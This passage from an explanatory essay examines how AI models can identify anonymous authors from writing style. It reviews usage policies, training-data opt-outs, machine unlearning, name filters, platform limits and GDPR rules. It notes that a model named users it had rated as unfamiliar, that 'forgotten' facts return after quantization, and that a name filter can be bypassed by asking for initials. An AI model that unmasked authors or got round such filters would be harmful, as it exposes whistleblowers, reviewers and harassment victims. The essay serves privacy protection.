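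OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by profiling their private information without permission. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, though Google may make exceptions for educational and scientific work. Neither policy mentions identifying who wrote a text. Unmasking a whistleblower would probably violate both policies, but identifying who wrote an unsigned novel might be allowed.

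All three companies would have trouble enforcing such rules, because people rarely announce that they want to harm someone. A company can suspend an account after a complaint, but the victim may never find out that anyone asked a model to identify them. The rules are more likely to work against a business that openly sells unmasking.

### Taking people out of the model

A model that refuses to identify authors still has the ability to do so. A more thorough approach would be to prevent the model from learning how particular people write, or to make it forget.

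Deleting old posts doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them. It might keep the posts out of a later model, unless the AI company or someone else has kept a copy.

Opting out works only before a company trains on the text. Anthropic says that its web crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the programs that may not collect its pages. But Anthropic also trains on datasets that it buys or that others have made public, and these may contain the same pages. Only the site's owner can edit the file, so people who comment on someone else's site can't use it to opt out. Meta came closer to a personal opt-out in 2025, when it let European users of Facebook and Instagram object before it trained on their public posts, but those objections don't bind other companies.

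AI companies could keep the text but replace each username, before training, with a random label that changes from thread to thread. The model would then be much less likely to link a writing style to a name. It might still learn the style, and so might still detect that two accounts write alike.

The filter would miss a name in a signature or in a reply that thanks someone. It would also do little for peer reviewers, whose papers need to carry their names so that a model can answer a student who asks who discovered something. The controlled training experiment described earlier could measure how much the filter helps if researchers added a group of writers whose names they had removed.

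For existing models, the main proposal is machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Training a new model without the data would be the surest method, but companies can't afford to do this for every removal request. Cheaper methods typically train the existing model a little further to steer it away from the unwanted answers, while trying to preserve the rest of its behavior.

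These methods have a poor record. In 2024 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released a test called TOFU, for which they invented 200 authors and taught a model facts about them. They then tried to make the model forget some of the authors and compared it with one that had never learned about those authors. None of the standard methods they tried worked well. Other researchers found the same year that forgotten facts could return when someone stored the model's weights less precisely, a common way to save memory. Models that had kept about a fifth of the unwanted knowledge showed more than four fifths of it after this change.

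Both tests concerned facts or passages, and a writing style is probably harder to remove because it has no single correct answer to suppress. A good way to check whether the removal worked would be to give the model new texts by the person at the highest reasoning effort, because extra reasoning can recover names that a quick answer misses. Asking the model whether it knows the person would not be enough, since Gemini 4 Argon identified many Reddit users it had rated as unfamiliar.

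A cruder alternative is to block the name without changing the model's weights. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Another was David Mayer, a name OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Such a filter also blocks harmless questions about the person and everyone who shares the name, and a user may get past it by asking for initials.

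### What platforms can change

Platforms can make it harder to collect writing samples. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly programs can download user data, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports, though they didn't test any of these measures. If a site limited downloads to 1,000 accounts a day, collecting the 89,000 in their Hacker News experiment would take about three months, but the limit wouldn't affect someone comparing a single target with 40 suspects.

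Limits also come too late for data already copied from the site. Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023, but archives of older posts still circulate. Reddit has also licensed its content to Google and OpenAI, so stopping other scrapers doesn't keep its users' posts out of those companies' training data. But a platform that sells such licenses is well placed to remove the usernames first.

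Deleting posts after a month would leave attackers fewer samples, but people often visit a forum for its old answers. Lermen and colleagues point out that their attack uses the same material that makes online communities worthwhile.

A site could take the less drastic step of giving each user a new name in every thread. The test on film comments showed that the more a person posts under one username, the easier they are to match. Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists, gave users new names in this way, but derived them partly from users' internet addresses. Lermen and colleagues report that Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen exploited weaknesses in the scheme and recovered the addresses behind 66% of posts. Random names would not have exposed the addresses.

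Even random names can't protect someone whom a model recognizes from one comment, so random names would help people who write little elsewhere more than prolific writers. They would also make it harder to build a reputation or recognize a troublemaker, so they suit a support forum better than a software project.

Before releasing a collection of text, organizations could test whether AI agents can identify the people in it. Lermen and colleagues suggest this check because a release can't be undone. Their agent cost $1 to $4 an attempt, so testing each of Anthropic's 125 interviews with scientists once would have cost at most $500.

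### When an anonymous text is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which means any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, even if no name is attached. The regulation's preamble says that whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available.

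On September 4, 2025, the EU Court of Justice applied this definition to anonymous comments in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, for their views. It passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte.

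The ruling has three parts that matter here:

- An opinion is an expression of its author's thinking, so it relates to the author whatever it is about.
- Data with the names replaced isn't personal data for everyone in every case. It depends on whether the person holding it has reasonable means of identifying the author, such as cross-checking it with other data.
- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments, so it had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

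The case was about codes, but the same reasoning should apply to style. An unsigned peer review is an opinion, so it relates to the reviewer. The conference knows the reviewer's name, which makes the review personal data for the conference. The review probably wasn't personal data for an outsider in 2020, but it may be now for an outsider with Fable 5.2, who can often identify the reviewer for a few cents.

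Identifiability also varies within a collection, because the model will have learned a lot about some authors and nothing about others. A publisher can't easily tell which are which, so the cautious course is to treat the whole collection as personal data.

An employer that compares a leaked letter with staff emails is processing personal data, however that term is interpreted, because it knows whose emails they are. It needs a legal basis, most likely a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the staff. Finding out who sold customer records might qualify, but trying to identify someone who reported faked safety inspections should not, especially where whistleblower law protects the report.

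The rules would be much stricter if writing style counted as biometric data. The GDPR's definition includes behavioral characteristics that technical processing can use to identify a person uniquely, and the law forbids using biometric data for that purpose, with limited exceptions. In 2012 the EU's data-protection authorities gave typing rhythm and gait as examples of behavioral biometrics. It is unclear whether regulators would extend the category to writing style, because word choice is less physical than those habits and a method that is often wrong may not identify anyone "uniquely".

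AI companies may have duties as well. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely to identify people in that data or to reveal their data in response to questions. The opinion concerns personal data in general, not recognition by style, but a model that convincingly imitates a named Reddit user would have trouble meeting that test. Regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data, and the board mentioned erasing the model itself as a possible remedy. Until unlearning works better, a single person who wants to be forgotten has few options short of having the whole model erased.

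Purely personal or household activity is outside the GDPR. A man searching at home for a former partner's anonymous posts could therefore argue that the regulation doesn't apply to him, at least until he publishes what he finds. His former partner would probably have to rely on laws against harassment or stalking.
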